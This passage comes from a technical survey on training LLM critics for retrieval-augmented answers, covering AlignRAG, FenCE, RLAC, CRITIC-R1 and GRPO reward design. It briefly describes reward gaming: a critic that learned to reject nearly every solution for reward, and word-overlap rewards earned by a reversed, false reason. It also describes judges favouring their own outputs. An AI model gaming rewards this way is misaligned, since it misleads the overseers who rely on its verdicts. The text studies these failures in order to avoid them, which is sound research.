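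SCRIT's check on the whole correction is stricter. When Tang and colleagues removed that check in a run with 10,000 examples, the critic's score for locating errors fell from 40.2% to 37.2%, while its score for correcting solutions fell from 56.8% to 56.0%. Faulty critiques in training data apparently harm a critic's ability to find an error more than its ability to reach the right answer.

A successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because the generator may have fixed the answer without help. In their experiments with weak critics, Jin and colleagues therefore required the revised answer to be correct and the critique to be relevant and useful as guidance. A developer could add a control by having the generator revise each answer eight times with the critique written for it and eight times with a critique of an answer to a different question. If the revision succeeds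 six times in both cases, the comparison gives no evidence that the critique helped.

### Differences in style

Two answers to the same question also differ in length, wording and layout, and a model can learn these differences instead of the factual ones. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied this in question-answering models. They trained Llama-3-8B on a collection of stories and then used preference optimisation to improve its recall. In each pair, the preferred answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own.

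A judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually right, and 85% in a second task on facts that change over time. In one example, the question asked how a character reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both answers correctly chose option C, but the preferred answer had 76 words and the rejected one had 116. Training on such a pair teaches the model nothing about facts, and ordinary preference optimisation makes the correct rejected answer less likely.

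| Preference training | Accuracy on questions about the stories | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.21% | |
| All pairs, ordinary method | 52.77% | −3.44 |
| Mainly pairs whose rejected answer was wrong | 56.45% | +0.24 |
| All pairs, corrected for length | 57.32% | +1.11 |
| Style-only pairs reversed | 59.17% | +2.96 |

The 3.44-point loss overstates the harm from style, because that run also used a higher learning rate. At the learning rate used for the last row, the ordinary method scored 56.01%, about the same as no preference training. The gain from reversing pairs is also uncertain, since three runs averaged 58.55% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

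Even if the style-only pairs are dropped, the remaining pairs push the model towards the reference style because they differ in style as well as fact. Suppose two of five pairs differ in both fact and style and three differ only in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse the three style-only pairs and give each a weight of 2/3, so that their combined push of −2 cancels the +2 from the other two. If a share p of the pairs differs in fact, the weight is p/(1 − p). This assumes that the style difference is about the same in every pair, and the cancellation is exact only at the start of training.

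A similar problem can arise in critics that learn by imitating written critiques, as in AlignRAG and SCRIT, although the result doesn't transfer to them directly. If the training data leave out the weak generator's correct answers, the critic can learn to treat that generator's style as a sign of error. AlignRAG also prompts the critique writer to bring the weak answer closer to the strong one, so the writer can easily present a difference in wording or detail as a fault.

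A developer can test a critic for this by rewriting 200 of the strong generator's correct answers in the weak generator's style and having people confirm that the claims are unchanged. If the critic's false alarm rate rises from 20% on the originals to 35% on the rewrites, style accounts for the extra 15 points. The developer can then add the weak generator's correct answers to the training data, using the 450 questions that both generators got right. The critique writer's prompt should also include an instruction to ignore length and layout.

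### Errors that are too easy

A very weak generator's errors tend to be obvious, so a critic trained on them may do badly on answers from strong generators. The developer should therefore report detection rates separately for each generator.

Using a stronger model to widen the gap between good and bad answers helped AlignRAG little. When Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to write the strong answers and the critiques, average scores changed by −0.5, +0.2 and +0.4 points for the three generators they tested. This change improved the good answers, but the errors presumably still came from the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B.

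Results from SCRIT suggest that the choice of model that produces the errors may matter less than expected. Tang and colleagues trained critics on solutions from one generator at a time. These critics scored between 39.2% and 40.9% at locating errors, compared with 40.2% for a critic trained on a mixture from all seven generators. The highest scores came from training on two of the smallest generators, with 1.5 billion parameters each. However, these small models specialise in mathematics, so they may not be weak at this task. SCRIT's filter also removes most hard cases from every generator. On problems where the seven generators gave seven different answers, only 15.5% of critiques passed. The remaining errors may therefore have been about equally easy to find, whichever generator made them.

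In the same study, training on very simple errors made a critic worse. Qwen2.5-72B inserted errors into correct solutions, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. A critic trained on 170,000 of these examples scored 49.0% at correcting solutions, down from 53.0% before training. The critic trained on contrastive critiques scored 58.3%. The variety of errors may be at least as important as the strength of the model that generates them.

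A practical remedy is to select errors by difficulty instead of source. The developer runs the untrained critic on each wrong answer eight times, then keeps only a few of the errors it catches every time and more of those it usually misses. People should check a sample of the missed errors, because some will be correct answers mislabeled as wrong.

### A critic that always finds a fault

AlignRAG describes the answer as "weak" in its prompt and instructs the critic to identify the answer's weaknesses and hallucinations. It uses the same wording in training and in use, and gives the critic no instruction for what to write when an answer is correct.

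Yang and colleagues trained a critic with reinforcement learning on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong. The critic soon rejected nearly every solution, since doing so earned the reward three times out of four. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

Fine-tuning on written critiques seems to tolerate more imbalance, as long as some correct answers remain. When Tang and colleagues made 75% of the solutions incorrect, the score for locating errors rose by 0.8 points and the correction score fell by 0.2. When they made 75% correct, the scores fell by 2.1 and 1.7 points, respectively. They did not test a set with only incorrect solutions, but *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) did, using 25,000 examples that included students' answers. The trained models averaged 36.8% on its benchmarks when all the students'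 answers were wrong, 38.6% when all were right and 39.9% with an equal mix. These scores measure accuracy at answering questions, so they are only indirect evidence about false alarms.

The developer can reveal the problem by running the critic on a few hundred correct answers, once with the original prompt and once with a neutral one, such as "State whether this answer contains an error." If false alarms fall sharply with the neutral prompt, changing the wording may be enough. Otherwise the critic needs more training examples in which the right response is to find no fault.

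### A comparison answer that is missing in use

According to equation 5 in the AlignRAG paper, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(c | q, D, y_weak, y_strong)

where c is the target critique, q the question, D the documents, and the other two terms are the weak and strong answers. Algorithm 4 describes the finished system, in which the critic receives only the question, the documents and the answer to be checked. If both are accurate, the critic trains with a strong answer that it won't have in use.

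Such a critic could learn to compare the two answers without reading the documents. In the Great Fire example, it could reject the weak answer because the strong answer clears Robert Hubert, without checking the date in Document 2. It would then have no method for judging a single answer.

The training prompt in the paper's appendix contradicts equation 5. The prompt's input contains only the weak answer, and the strong answer comes after the critique in the target output. The prompt probably shows what Wei and colleagues ran, since it gives the critic the same instruction as the finished system's prompt. But the paper's pseudocode for training agrees with the equation, so the paper alone doesn't establish which version they used.

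The version in the prompt avoids the mismatch but trains the critic partly to write answers. If the critique has 60 tokens and the strong answer has 140, 70% of the terms in the training loss come from the answer. A developer can test how much this matters by deleting any proposed answer from the critic's output before the generator reads it. If most of the improvement disappears, the critic was helping mainly by answering the question.

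For the version in equation 5, the test is to measure the critic's detection rate with and without the strong answer in its input. A fall from 80% to 45% would show that the critic depends on that answer. SCRIT and Yang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by leaving the reference out of the critic's input. Yang and colleagues also forbid the critique writer to mention a "ground truth" or "official solution". But a critique can still depend on the reference without naming it, as the football critique does when it uses a figure of 64 that it never derives. A second model, given only the critic's input, can catch this by checking whether each reason follows.

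### A critic related to the generator

AlignRAG uses Llama-3.1-8B to write the strong answers, as the base model for the critic, and as one of the three generators in the tests. When Llama is the generator, the critic is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose answers it checks. A factual error encoded in Llama's weights could therefore affect the answer being checked, the strong answer used for contrast, and the critic's judgment.

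This did no visible harm to accuracy. Adding the contrast to the training critiques raised the average score by 3.5 points with the Llama generator and by 3.3 and 2.2 points with the two Qwen generators. But Wei and colleagues never measure self-preference, and only state that separating the critic from the generator's own output reduces it.

Accuracy can improve while the bias stays the same. Suppose training raises the critic's detection rate from 40% to 60% on Llama's errors and from 50% to 70% on matched errors by Qwen. Both generators will give better answers after revision, but the critic will still miss Llama's errors 10 percentage points more often.

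It is safer to use three different model families for the generator, the critic and the strong answers. AlignRAG's results with Qwen2.5-72B as the strong model are weak evidence that this matters, since the Llama generator gained 0.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5. However, Qwen2.5-14B gained 0.2, and differences this small could easily be chance.

### Possible errors in the CRITIC-R1 comparison

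The outside test in which AlignRAG did badly can't show which of these failures matters most. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy, word overlap, and similarity in meaning, as scored by the SBERT model, on five datasets. AlignRAG scored below Search-R1 on 14 of the 15 figures.

Some columns may be in the wrong order. Answers that share many words usually have similar meanings, so the SBERT score should be higher than the word overlap. It is lower for AlignRAG on four of the five datasets and for Self-Refine on three, but never for any other system. Swapping the two columns would also explain the mismatch on TriviaQA, because AlignRAG's overlap there would become 42.7%, close to its accuracy. Reordering wouldn't help AlignRAG, though, because at least 14 of its 15 figures would remain below Search-R1's in any order within each dataset.

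A more serious problem is that the test may not represent AlignRAG fairly. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt AlignRAG with a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B instead of Llama-3.1-8B. On the NQ dataset, its accuracy was 16.2 points below Search-R1's, whereas revising Search-R1's answers with an untrained critic of the same size lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. Bad critiques alone are unlikely to explain a gap five times as large, so other differences in the set-up probably contributed.

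## Checking critiques against retrieved evidence

Even a well-trained critic will sometimes object to a true statement. Its critique makes factual claims of its own, and a generator that acts on a false one may replace a correct sentence with a wrong one. Human critics make false claims too. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,161 reviews written for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and found 20 false or unsupported claims about the papers under review. A developer can catch many such errors by checking each critique against retrieved documents before passing it to the generator.

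### Checking one claim at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer and the critique into single claims.
2. Search for documents that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled.
4. Keep the complaints that the documents support, drop those they contradict, and soften the rest.

In an invented example, a user asks about the history of Saltby Pier. The generator answers, "Saltby Pier opened in 1888. Thomas Orrell designed it. A storm destroyed it in 1953." The critic objects to all three sentences. A search then finds a newspaper report of the opening ceremony (Document 1) and a page of council minutes from 1953 (Document 2).

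| Claim in the answer | Critic's complaint | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pier opened in 1888 | It opened in 1889 | Document 1 dates the ceremony to 12 May 1888 | Drop the complaint |
| Thomas Orrell designed it | Orrell designed only the bandstand | Neither document mentions a designer | Soften to "The documents do not name the designer" |
| A storm destroyed it in 1953 | A fire destroyed it | Document 2 records a fire | Keep the complaint and quote Document 2 |

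The critic was wrong about the opening date, and without the check the generator might have changed 1888 to 1889. The softened complaint keeps the warning that the generator has no source for Orrell but drops the critic's unsupported story about the bandstand.

A model that tidies up a critique while splitting it into claims can hide the errors that the check should find. *EnGRICH* (2026) prompts the model not to correct mistakes, add evidence or leave out weak claims, and to include a word-for-word excerpt from the critique with each claim. The model must also preserve whether a claim is positive or negative, which matters when a critic repeats a false statement in order to reject it. If the splitter turns "The answer wrongly blames a storm" into "A storm destroyed the pier", the documents will contradict the extracted claim, and the program will drop a valid complaint. Lin and colleagues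 found a similar problem in real reviews, where their detector flagged reviewers for exaggerated claims that the reviewers had quoted from the paper.

The search should not favour either side. A query for "Saltby Pier fire" may return only pages about fires, so "how was Saltby Pier destroyed" is better. The developer can also require the critic to supply the evidence. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critique is valid only if it includes a "witness", such as a counterexample or a contradiction, that a verifier can check and uphold within a fixed budget. For answers based on documents, the witness could be a quoted sentence.

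Checking claims separately also catches errors that the filter used by Jin and colleagues could miss. The Saltby critique could pass that filter if the generator corrected the stated cause of the pier's destruction and ignored the complaint about the opening date. A critic trained on that critique would then learn from the false complaint as well as the true one.

Lin and colleagues' main experiment supports checking small pieces of text. They inserted false claims into human-written reviews and asked models to detect them, scoring the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. GPT-5.2 scored 0.21 on whole reviews and 0.56 on single sentences. Four existing fact-checking systems scored no more than 0.03 on whole reviews. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored 0.81 on whole reviews and 0.87 on single sentences.

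However, even a good checker has low precision when errors are rare. On the 1,161 real reviews, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught all 20 errors but had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the model flagged about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 faulty ones. A developer who discarded every flagged critique would mostly discard good ones. It is safer to drop a complaint only when the checker can quote a passage that contradicts it.

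### Early results with a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) showed early on how much a model's criticism improves when it can search. (CRITIC is a different system from the later CRITIC-R1.) A model answered a question, wrote Google queries to check its answer, read up to 400 characters from the top result for each query, and then criticised and rewrote the answer. It could check and rewrite for up to three rounds. As a control, the researchers removed the search engine and had the model write the "evidence" itself, with the same prompt.

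The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answers, averaged over three sets of 500 questions:

| | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Revised using evidence the model wrote | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| Revised using search results | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Revised using search results, wrong answers only | 70.0 | 74.5 |

Without search, the older model gained nothing from criticising itself and ChatGPT gained 2.3 points. With search, they gained 5.6 and 7.7 points. The scores in the last row, where an answer key is used to leave correct answers alone, are nearly five points higher for both models, so even with search results the models made some correct answers worse.

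### FenCE: training a model to judge claims

CRITIC relied on prompting, whereas Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a model called FenCE for the judging step. FenCE reads a claim and documents, writes a critique explaining how they relate, and labels the claim as supported, contradictory or unverified.

The researchers started from public datasets in which people had judged whether claims in model-written summaries, answers and dialogue agreed with a source document. Most of these datasets give a label without a reason, so the researchers had Llama-3-70B-chat write a critique followed by its own label. They kept only the examples where the model's label matched the human one, which gave them critiques for 77.2% of the examples.

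The source documents also lacked variety, since most came from news and Wikipedia. To add variety, the researchers had Llama-3-70B-chat write queries for Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, and then judge the claim against the results. They added the new documents to the training data if this verdict matched the human label for the original document, which happened for 54.1% of examples. When they checked 45 examples by hand, 43 of the critiques and 44 of the document sets were accurate.

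They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-chat on the result and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets of claims that people have checked against documents. The score is balanced accuracy:

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-chat, before training | 66.4% |
| Trained on the original labels | 71.8% |
| Trained with critiques added | 73.7% |
| Trained with critiques and new documents (FenCE) | 74.7% |
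| Llama-3-70B-chat | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |

The human labels alone accounted for 5.4 points of the 8.3-point gain, the critiques for 1.9 and the new documents for 1.0. FenCE also beat the much larger model that wrote its critiques, probably because the human labels had filtered out many of that model's mistakes. The benchmark supplies a document with every claim, so it doesn't show how well FenCE would work when a search returns the wrong pages.

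### Leaving out facts the generator does not know

Xie and colleagues then used FenCE to make generators more accurate. A generator wrote several answers to each prompt, and FenCE checked every claim in them against search results. If FenCE did not find a claim supported, the researchers prompted the generator, without showing it any documents, to judge whether the claim was factual. If it output "unknown", they had it remove the false information. Otherwise they had it correct the claim using FenCE's critique. FenCE scored the original and revised answers by their share of supported claims, and the researchers trained the generator on the best ones, first with fine-tuning and then with preference optimisation.

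Xie and colleagues remove unfamiliar facts because training a generator on them can increase false statements, and they cite earlier research suggesting this. Suppose a generator gives the wrong birth year for an obscure composer, and FenCE finds the right one. Training the generator to write the correct year also trains it to state dates that it barely remembers, so it may then invent dates for other composers. A critic that corrects answers while the system is in use doesn't need to remove unfamiliar facts, because the generator can copy the date from a document in its prompt and its weights don't change.

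On FActScore, which splits biographies into single facts and checks each one, Llama-2-7B-chat's share of correct facts rose 16.86 percentage points to 55.43%. The number of correct facts per biography stayed at about 11, while the number of wrong ones fell from 17 to just under 9. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose 17.64 points to 56.47%. Llama-3-8B-chat gained 14.45 points on FActScore and 8.25 on TruthfulQA.

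The rule about unfamiliar facts accounts for little of this. When Llama-3-8B-chat corrected every error, including those about unfamiliar facts, it scored 64.37% on FActScore, versus 65.41% with the full method. The FActScore test used the same three search tools as training, so a false statement that those tools support would count as correct in both. The TruthfulQA result is stronger evidence in this respect, because a separate model scored the answers.

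### RLAC: checking only the likeliest error

An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts, so checking every claim takes a lot of work. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic picks out one fact as likely wrong, and an external validator checks only that fact. For biographies, the validator confirms that the text contains the fact and compares it with Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator 0 if the fact is wrong, and the reverse if it is right.

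Let R(c) be 1 if claim c is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A biography has no errors when the product of R(c) over all its claims is 1, or equivalently, when the smallest R(c) is 1. Checking the worst claim is therefore enough, as long as the critic can find it. The generator trains to maximise the expected value of R(c) for the claim the critic picks, and the critic trains to minimise it.

*RLAC* compares this approach with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact. With Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% using about 77,000 checks during training. FactTune-FS reached 86.7% with about 439,000 checks. On average, RLAC's biographies contained fewer wrong facts (3.0 against 3.8) but also slightly fewer correct ones (24.3 against 25.1). FActScore was both the validator in training and the final measure, so the test would not reveal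 errors that the validator tends to miss.

Two further runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B show why the validator and the critic's training matter. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When they kept the validator but stopped the critic from learning, accuracy rose to 82.5%, a little above the full method's 81.7%. But the generator achieved this partly by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6, because it had learned to avoid the kinds of statement the frozen critic flagged.

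About 81% of the facts that the frozen critic flagged were correct. For the critic that kept learning, the figure was still about 60% after 16 rounds. One reason is that the critic had to flag a fact in every biography, even when few errors remained. Still, a generator that acted on these flags without checking them would often have changed a correct fact. The validator prevents that, but it cannot find errors that the critic doesn't flag.

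### When the search fails

All of these methods depend on finding the right documents. *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong answers from 15 models and sorted the errors into seven broad types, 19 narrower ones and more than 4,000 detailed labels. In answers by two small generators, 41.3% of errors came from retrieval and the rest from the generator's use of the documents. Incomplete material accounted for 21.2% of all errors, irrelevant material for 17.1% and wrong material for 2.9%. The last figure may be too low, because models did most of the labelling and could easily overlook a false document that reads well.

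These categories are useful because different errors need different repairs. If the documents lack the answer, the system should search again, because rewriting the answer will not help. Dong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter critic to identify the type of error, and a planning model then chose whether to search again, rephrase the question or rewrite the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, this raised the average score over seven datasets from 28.7 to 34.0.

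AlignRAG prepares its critic for poor retrieval by including unhelpful documents in its training data. For each dataset, Wei and colleagues included 600 questions with unhelpful documents (200 unrelated and 400 on the right topic) and 1,400 with documents containing all or part of the answer. Some of these 1,400 had supporting evidence in only one of the five documents, while others had it in all five. A critic trained on this mixture should learn that documents can be useless, which it could not learn if every example included the answer.

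AlignRAG outperformed Self-Refine in tests where the documents did not contain the answer. The largest margins were 5.6 points on NaturalQuestions with Qwen2.5-7B and 3.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Llama-3.1-8B. AlignRAG also led when the documents did contain the answer, for example by 4.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Qwen2.5-14B.

The results with unhelpful documents also show little about checking evidence. If no document contains the answer, a correct answer has to come mostly from what the models already know, and Wei and colleagues attribute the result partly to the base model's knowledge. The critic may have recalled the answer and passed it to the generator, which improves accuracy but leaves the user without a source. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that their critiques get worse when none of the documents is relevant. In that case, the critic should report that the search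 failed instead of criticising the answer.

False documents are harder to handle, because a search that returns one looks successful. If the council minutes had wrongly blamed a storm for the loss of Saltby Pier, the check would have rejected the critic's true complaint. Consulting several sources helps only if they are independent, since ten websites that copied the same minutes would repeat the same error.

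### Unsupported is not the same as false

When the retrieved documents don't settle a claim, the critic should call it unsupported rather than false. Suppose a search fails to settle 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Calling all 100 false would raise 70 false alarms, while calling them unsupported would be correct every time. The two verdicts also require different responses from the generator. It should correct a claim that the documents contradict. If the documents don't address the claim, it can search again, tell the user that it found no source, or remove the claim where a mistake would be dangerous.

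FenCE has separate labels for contradictory and unverified claims, but it treats both as errors when it scores an answer. This is reasonable for training a generator to be cautious, but it penalises true statements that the search misses. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* distinguishes a claim that an answer is incorrect from a claim that nobody can verify it because steps or assumptions are missing.

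The way Xie and colleagues added documents also leaves the training data with few examples of an important case, a claim that one document does not settle and another confirms. Suppose a summary gives a mayor's age as 52, but the original article does not mention it, so the human label is "unverified". If Bing finds a page confirming the age, Llama-3-70B-chat will label the claim "supported", and the program will discard the new page because the labels disagree. A critic will meet such claims when it searches again.

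### Does evidence reduce self-preference?

Retrieved documents could make a critic fairer by giving it evidence besides what it learned in training. Or they could just supply missing facts, which would help it find more errors in every model's answers but leave it more lenient towards its own. The CRITIC results fit either explanation, because Gou and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the revised answers.

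Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, came closer to testing this. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B rated passages from one to five. People wrote some of the passages, and the two models wrote the others as paraphrases that kept the same facts. GPT-3.5 rated its own versions 0.13 higher than the human ones for general quality, but showed no significant preference when asked how well a passage would help answer a particular question. With the same change in question, LLaMA-2's preference for its own versions shrank from 0.37 to 0.23 on one dataset but grew from 0.24 to 0.56 on the other.

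Much of this is a preference for model-written text in general. In the dataset where LLaMA-2 rated its own passages 0.56 above the human ones, it also rated GPT-3.5's 0.44 above them, so only 0.12 of the preference is specific to its own writing. The experiment also changed the judges' question and did not give them evidence about a disputed claim. Still, on that same dataset, LLaMA-2 rated its own passages above human ones even when its own contained a false answer. As more web pages come from language models, a critic may retrieve text by its own model and trust it too readily.

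In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked their own medical answers 1.22 positions higher on average than outside judges did. This bias persisted with and without a list of criteria that included accuracy and source quality, but the judges had no documents to consult. Repeating the rankings with relevant documents would show whether providing evidence reduces the bias.

A more informative test would run the matched comparison of miss rates with and without documents. The figures here are invented:

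| | Own errors missed | Others' matched errors missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| With documents, possible result A | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| With documents, possible result B | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

In result A, the documents help the critic equally with all errors, so they add knowledge without making the critic fairer. In result B, the gap almost closes, but the documents may have either reduced favouritism or corrected a false belief that caused both the critic's own answer and its failure to spot the error.

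The tester can separate these explanations by borrowing a step from Chen and colleagues, who asked each model every question five times without documents to find out which ones it could already answer. On questions that the critic gets right all five times, documents add little knowledge. If they still narrow the gap there, they have probably changed how the critic judges its own answers. The critic rarely gets these questions wrong, so the tester may need to sample 100 answers to each one to find enough errors. Another run with unrelated documents of the same length would show whether the change comes from the evidence or just from having documents in the prompt.

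If the gap narrows only on questions the critic could not answer alone, the documents are mainly supplying knowledge. The developer should then put more effort into search, but still expect the critic to be lenient towards its own errors when the search finds nothing.

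## Training the critic by imitation, preferences and rewards

The developer now has a set of answers, each with a label and a checked critique. The critic can learn by copying these critiques, by being shown which of two critiques is better, or by writing its own and receiving a score for each. Most of the recent systems described below start with copying and finish with scores, because copying alone can leave a critic too willing to approve wrong answers.

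### Copying the critiques

Wei and colleagues call the first method critique fine-tuning. For one training example, the loss is

−log p(c | q, D, y) = −Σ log p(cₜ | q, D, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

where cₜ is the t-th token of the target critique. The critic predicts each token from the question, the documents, the answer and the part of the critique that comes before it. In the library example, the target critique calls a sentence "unsupported". If the critic gives that word a probability of 0.02, the word adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7.

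AlignRAG trains its critic by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples for two epochs (two passes through the data). It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. The rank r, here 16, sets how thin they are, and α, here 64, scales their effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A have 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% of the original's roughly 16.8 million. The training therefore needed only two graphics processors.

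### Learning from pairs of critiques

Wei and colleagues also tried critique preference optimisation. Each training example has two critiques, a better one c⁺ from a strong model and a worse one c⁻ from a weak model. The loss is

−log σ(β log [p(c⁺) / p(c⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), β is a constant, and both probabilities depend on the question, documents and answer. With β = 0.1, a log ratio of 5 gives a loss of 0.47, and a log ratio of 20 gives 0.13. Training can widen the gap by making the good critique more probable or by making the bad one less probable. In the second case, the critic learns what to avoid without getting better at writing what the generator needs.

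This method did worse than imitation with all three generators. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 48.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.9 for imitation. With the other two generators, it averaged 51.0 against 53.6 and 47.1 against 51.1. About 60% of the gap with Qwen2.5-7B came from HotpotQA and SQuAD, the two benchmarks that supplied no training questions.

Wei and colleagues say little about the cause, but their prompts suggest one. The imitation target also includes the better answer, while the preference pairs contain only critiques, so the imitation critic may have passed better answers to the generator. The preference critic's 48.9 is close to the 49.6 that an imitation critic scored when its training critiques came from weak answers alone. Another possible cause is the large difference in ability between the models that wrote the two critiques in each pair. The critic could have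 learned to tell the critiques apart by fluency, without learning which one identified a real error.

The printed prompt for preference training also has its labels reversed, with the weak critique marked as chosen. This is probably a misprint, because the preference-trained critic beat the untrained one with every generator (48.9 against 47.3 for Qwen2.5-7B), which would be surprising if it had been trained to prefer weak critiques.

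A fairer test would leave the better answer out of the imitation target and draw both critiques in each pair from the same model, with one critique finding the error and the other missing it. Until someone runs that test, the four-point gap is evidence against this version of preference training, but weaker evidence about preference training in general.

### The leniency that imitation can leave behind

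In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured a critic after imitation and again after reinforcement learning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solves mathematics problems and checks its own work instead of relying on a separate critic. After each step, it writes a short critique and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

For the imitation stage, the researchers had GPT-5 write critiques of the model's solutions. They discarded any solution where GPT-5's score for the final answer disagreed with the answer key, which left 5,056 examples. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of 1 whenever its score for its own final answer matched the key.

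| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for solving problems and keeping to the format | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| The same, with a reward for accurate critiques | 89.8% | 42.6% |

After imitation, the model called only 4% of its answers wrong, although 27% were. The filter had removed examples with a wrong label on the final answer, so bad labels are unlikely to explain this. The imitation loss is a more likely cause, because it counts every token and the verdict is only one of them. Suppose a critique has 60 tokens, and the critic gives the right verdict a probability of 0.1 and each of the other tokens a probability of 0.7. The verdict then contributes 2.3 to a total loss of 23.3, or about 10%. Training can therefore reduce the loss a lot by improving the wording, even if the verdict is still wrong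 nine times out of ten. The critic can also keep the loss low by repeating the most common label, "correct", which applied to about four in five steps in the test solutions.

The critique reward depends only on the verdict, so good wording can't compensate for a wrong verdict. Training with this reward roughly doubled the share of its own wrong answers that the model caught, from 21.2% to 42.6%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 10.2%. The model became less lenient when judging its own answers, but Xu and colleagues did not test it on matched errors by other models, so it is unclear whether it became fairer or just stricter about all answers. They also trained only one small model, once, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or training runs.

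### How a critic learns from scores

Reinforcement learning requires a label for each answer but no written critique for the critic to copy, and labels are often much easier to get. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic for AI agents that write software. The critic first learned to imitate the written reasoning that came with 8.7% of its training data. The other 91.3% had only the results of automatic tests, so the critic then learned from a reward of +1 for each verdict that agreed with the tests. Yang and colleagues also trained Critic-4B, the table-checking critic, by imitation first and reinforcement learning second. They say imitation teaches the output format and some of the stronger model's habits of checking, which makes the reinforcement learning more stable.

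Several of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes critiques with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. A penalty limits how far the critic moves from the starting model.

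If every critique in a group receives the same reward, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so the critic learns nothing from that answer. A critic that flagged every wrong answer with probability 0.114 would produce at least one flag in eight attempts 62% of the time, which is enough to learn from. But a real critic will flag obvious errors often and convincing ones almost never, so all eight critiques of a convincing wrong answer may approve it and receive the same low reward. The developer therefore needs to include errors that the critic catches occasionally, and may need more imitation training on the kinds it never catches.

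### CRITIC-R1's critiques and labels

CRITIC-R1, which Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, shows how a more detailed reward works. The critic, based on Qwen2.5-3B, reads everything that a Qwen2.5-7B generator produced: its reasoning, its search query, the five retrieved documents and its answer. It then fills in four fields. For the library answer they might be:

- **Verdict:** incorrect
- **Location:** the final answer
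- **Reason:** Document 2 gives June 2020 for the reading room only.
- **Fix:** Give January 2021 as the date when the rest of the building reopened.

The verdict can also be "correct" or "unsure", and the location can be the reasoning or a particular document.

A stronger language model, the teacher, supplies the labels for 5,000 HotpotQA questions. Given the reference answer, it writes several critiques of each attempt. A program takes the most common verdict, such as "incorrect" or "unsure", as the label. Among the critiques with that verdict, it keeps the one that scores highest for its keywords, location, reason and fix. Voting removes the teacher's occasional mistakes but not those it makes every time.

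The critic first learns the format through a brief round of imitation, then trains in two stages. In the first, it receives a small reward for using the format and a larger one that depends on its verdict, with penalties for empty or generic critiques. The second stage adds a reward for diagnosing the error's location, reason and fix, but only when the verdict matches the teacher's, so a critic that wrongly flags a correct answer receives nothing for a plausible explanation of the supposed error.

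The rewards for the reason and fix measure how many words they share with the teacher's versions, and the fix also earns credit for including certain keywords. Word overlap is a crude test of meaning, because a false sentence can contain exactly the same words as a true one. For example, if the teacher's reason is "The reading room reopened in June 2020, not the whole building", the critic could write "The whole building reopened in June 2020, not the reading room" and earn the maximum reward.

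### What the verdict table rewards

| Critic's verdict | Reward if the teacher's label is "correct" | Reward if it is "incorrect" | Reward if it is "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unsure | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The penalty is 1.0 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a missed error. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of a correct answer, with the verdicts "correct", "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure". Their rewards are 0.7, 0.7, −1.0 and −0.1, with a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.70. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 0.89, 0.89, −1.53 and −0.25. The false alarm therefore has the largest effect of the four on the critic's update.

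The table also implies how sure the critic should be before it flags an answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, and leave aside items that the teacher labelled "unsure". The expected rewards are:

- "correct": 0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p
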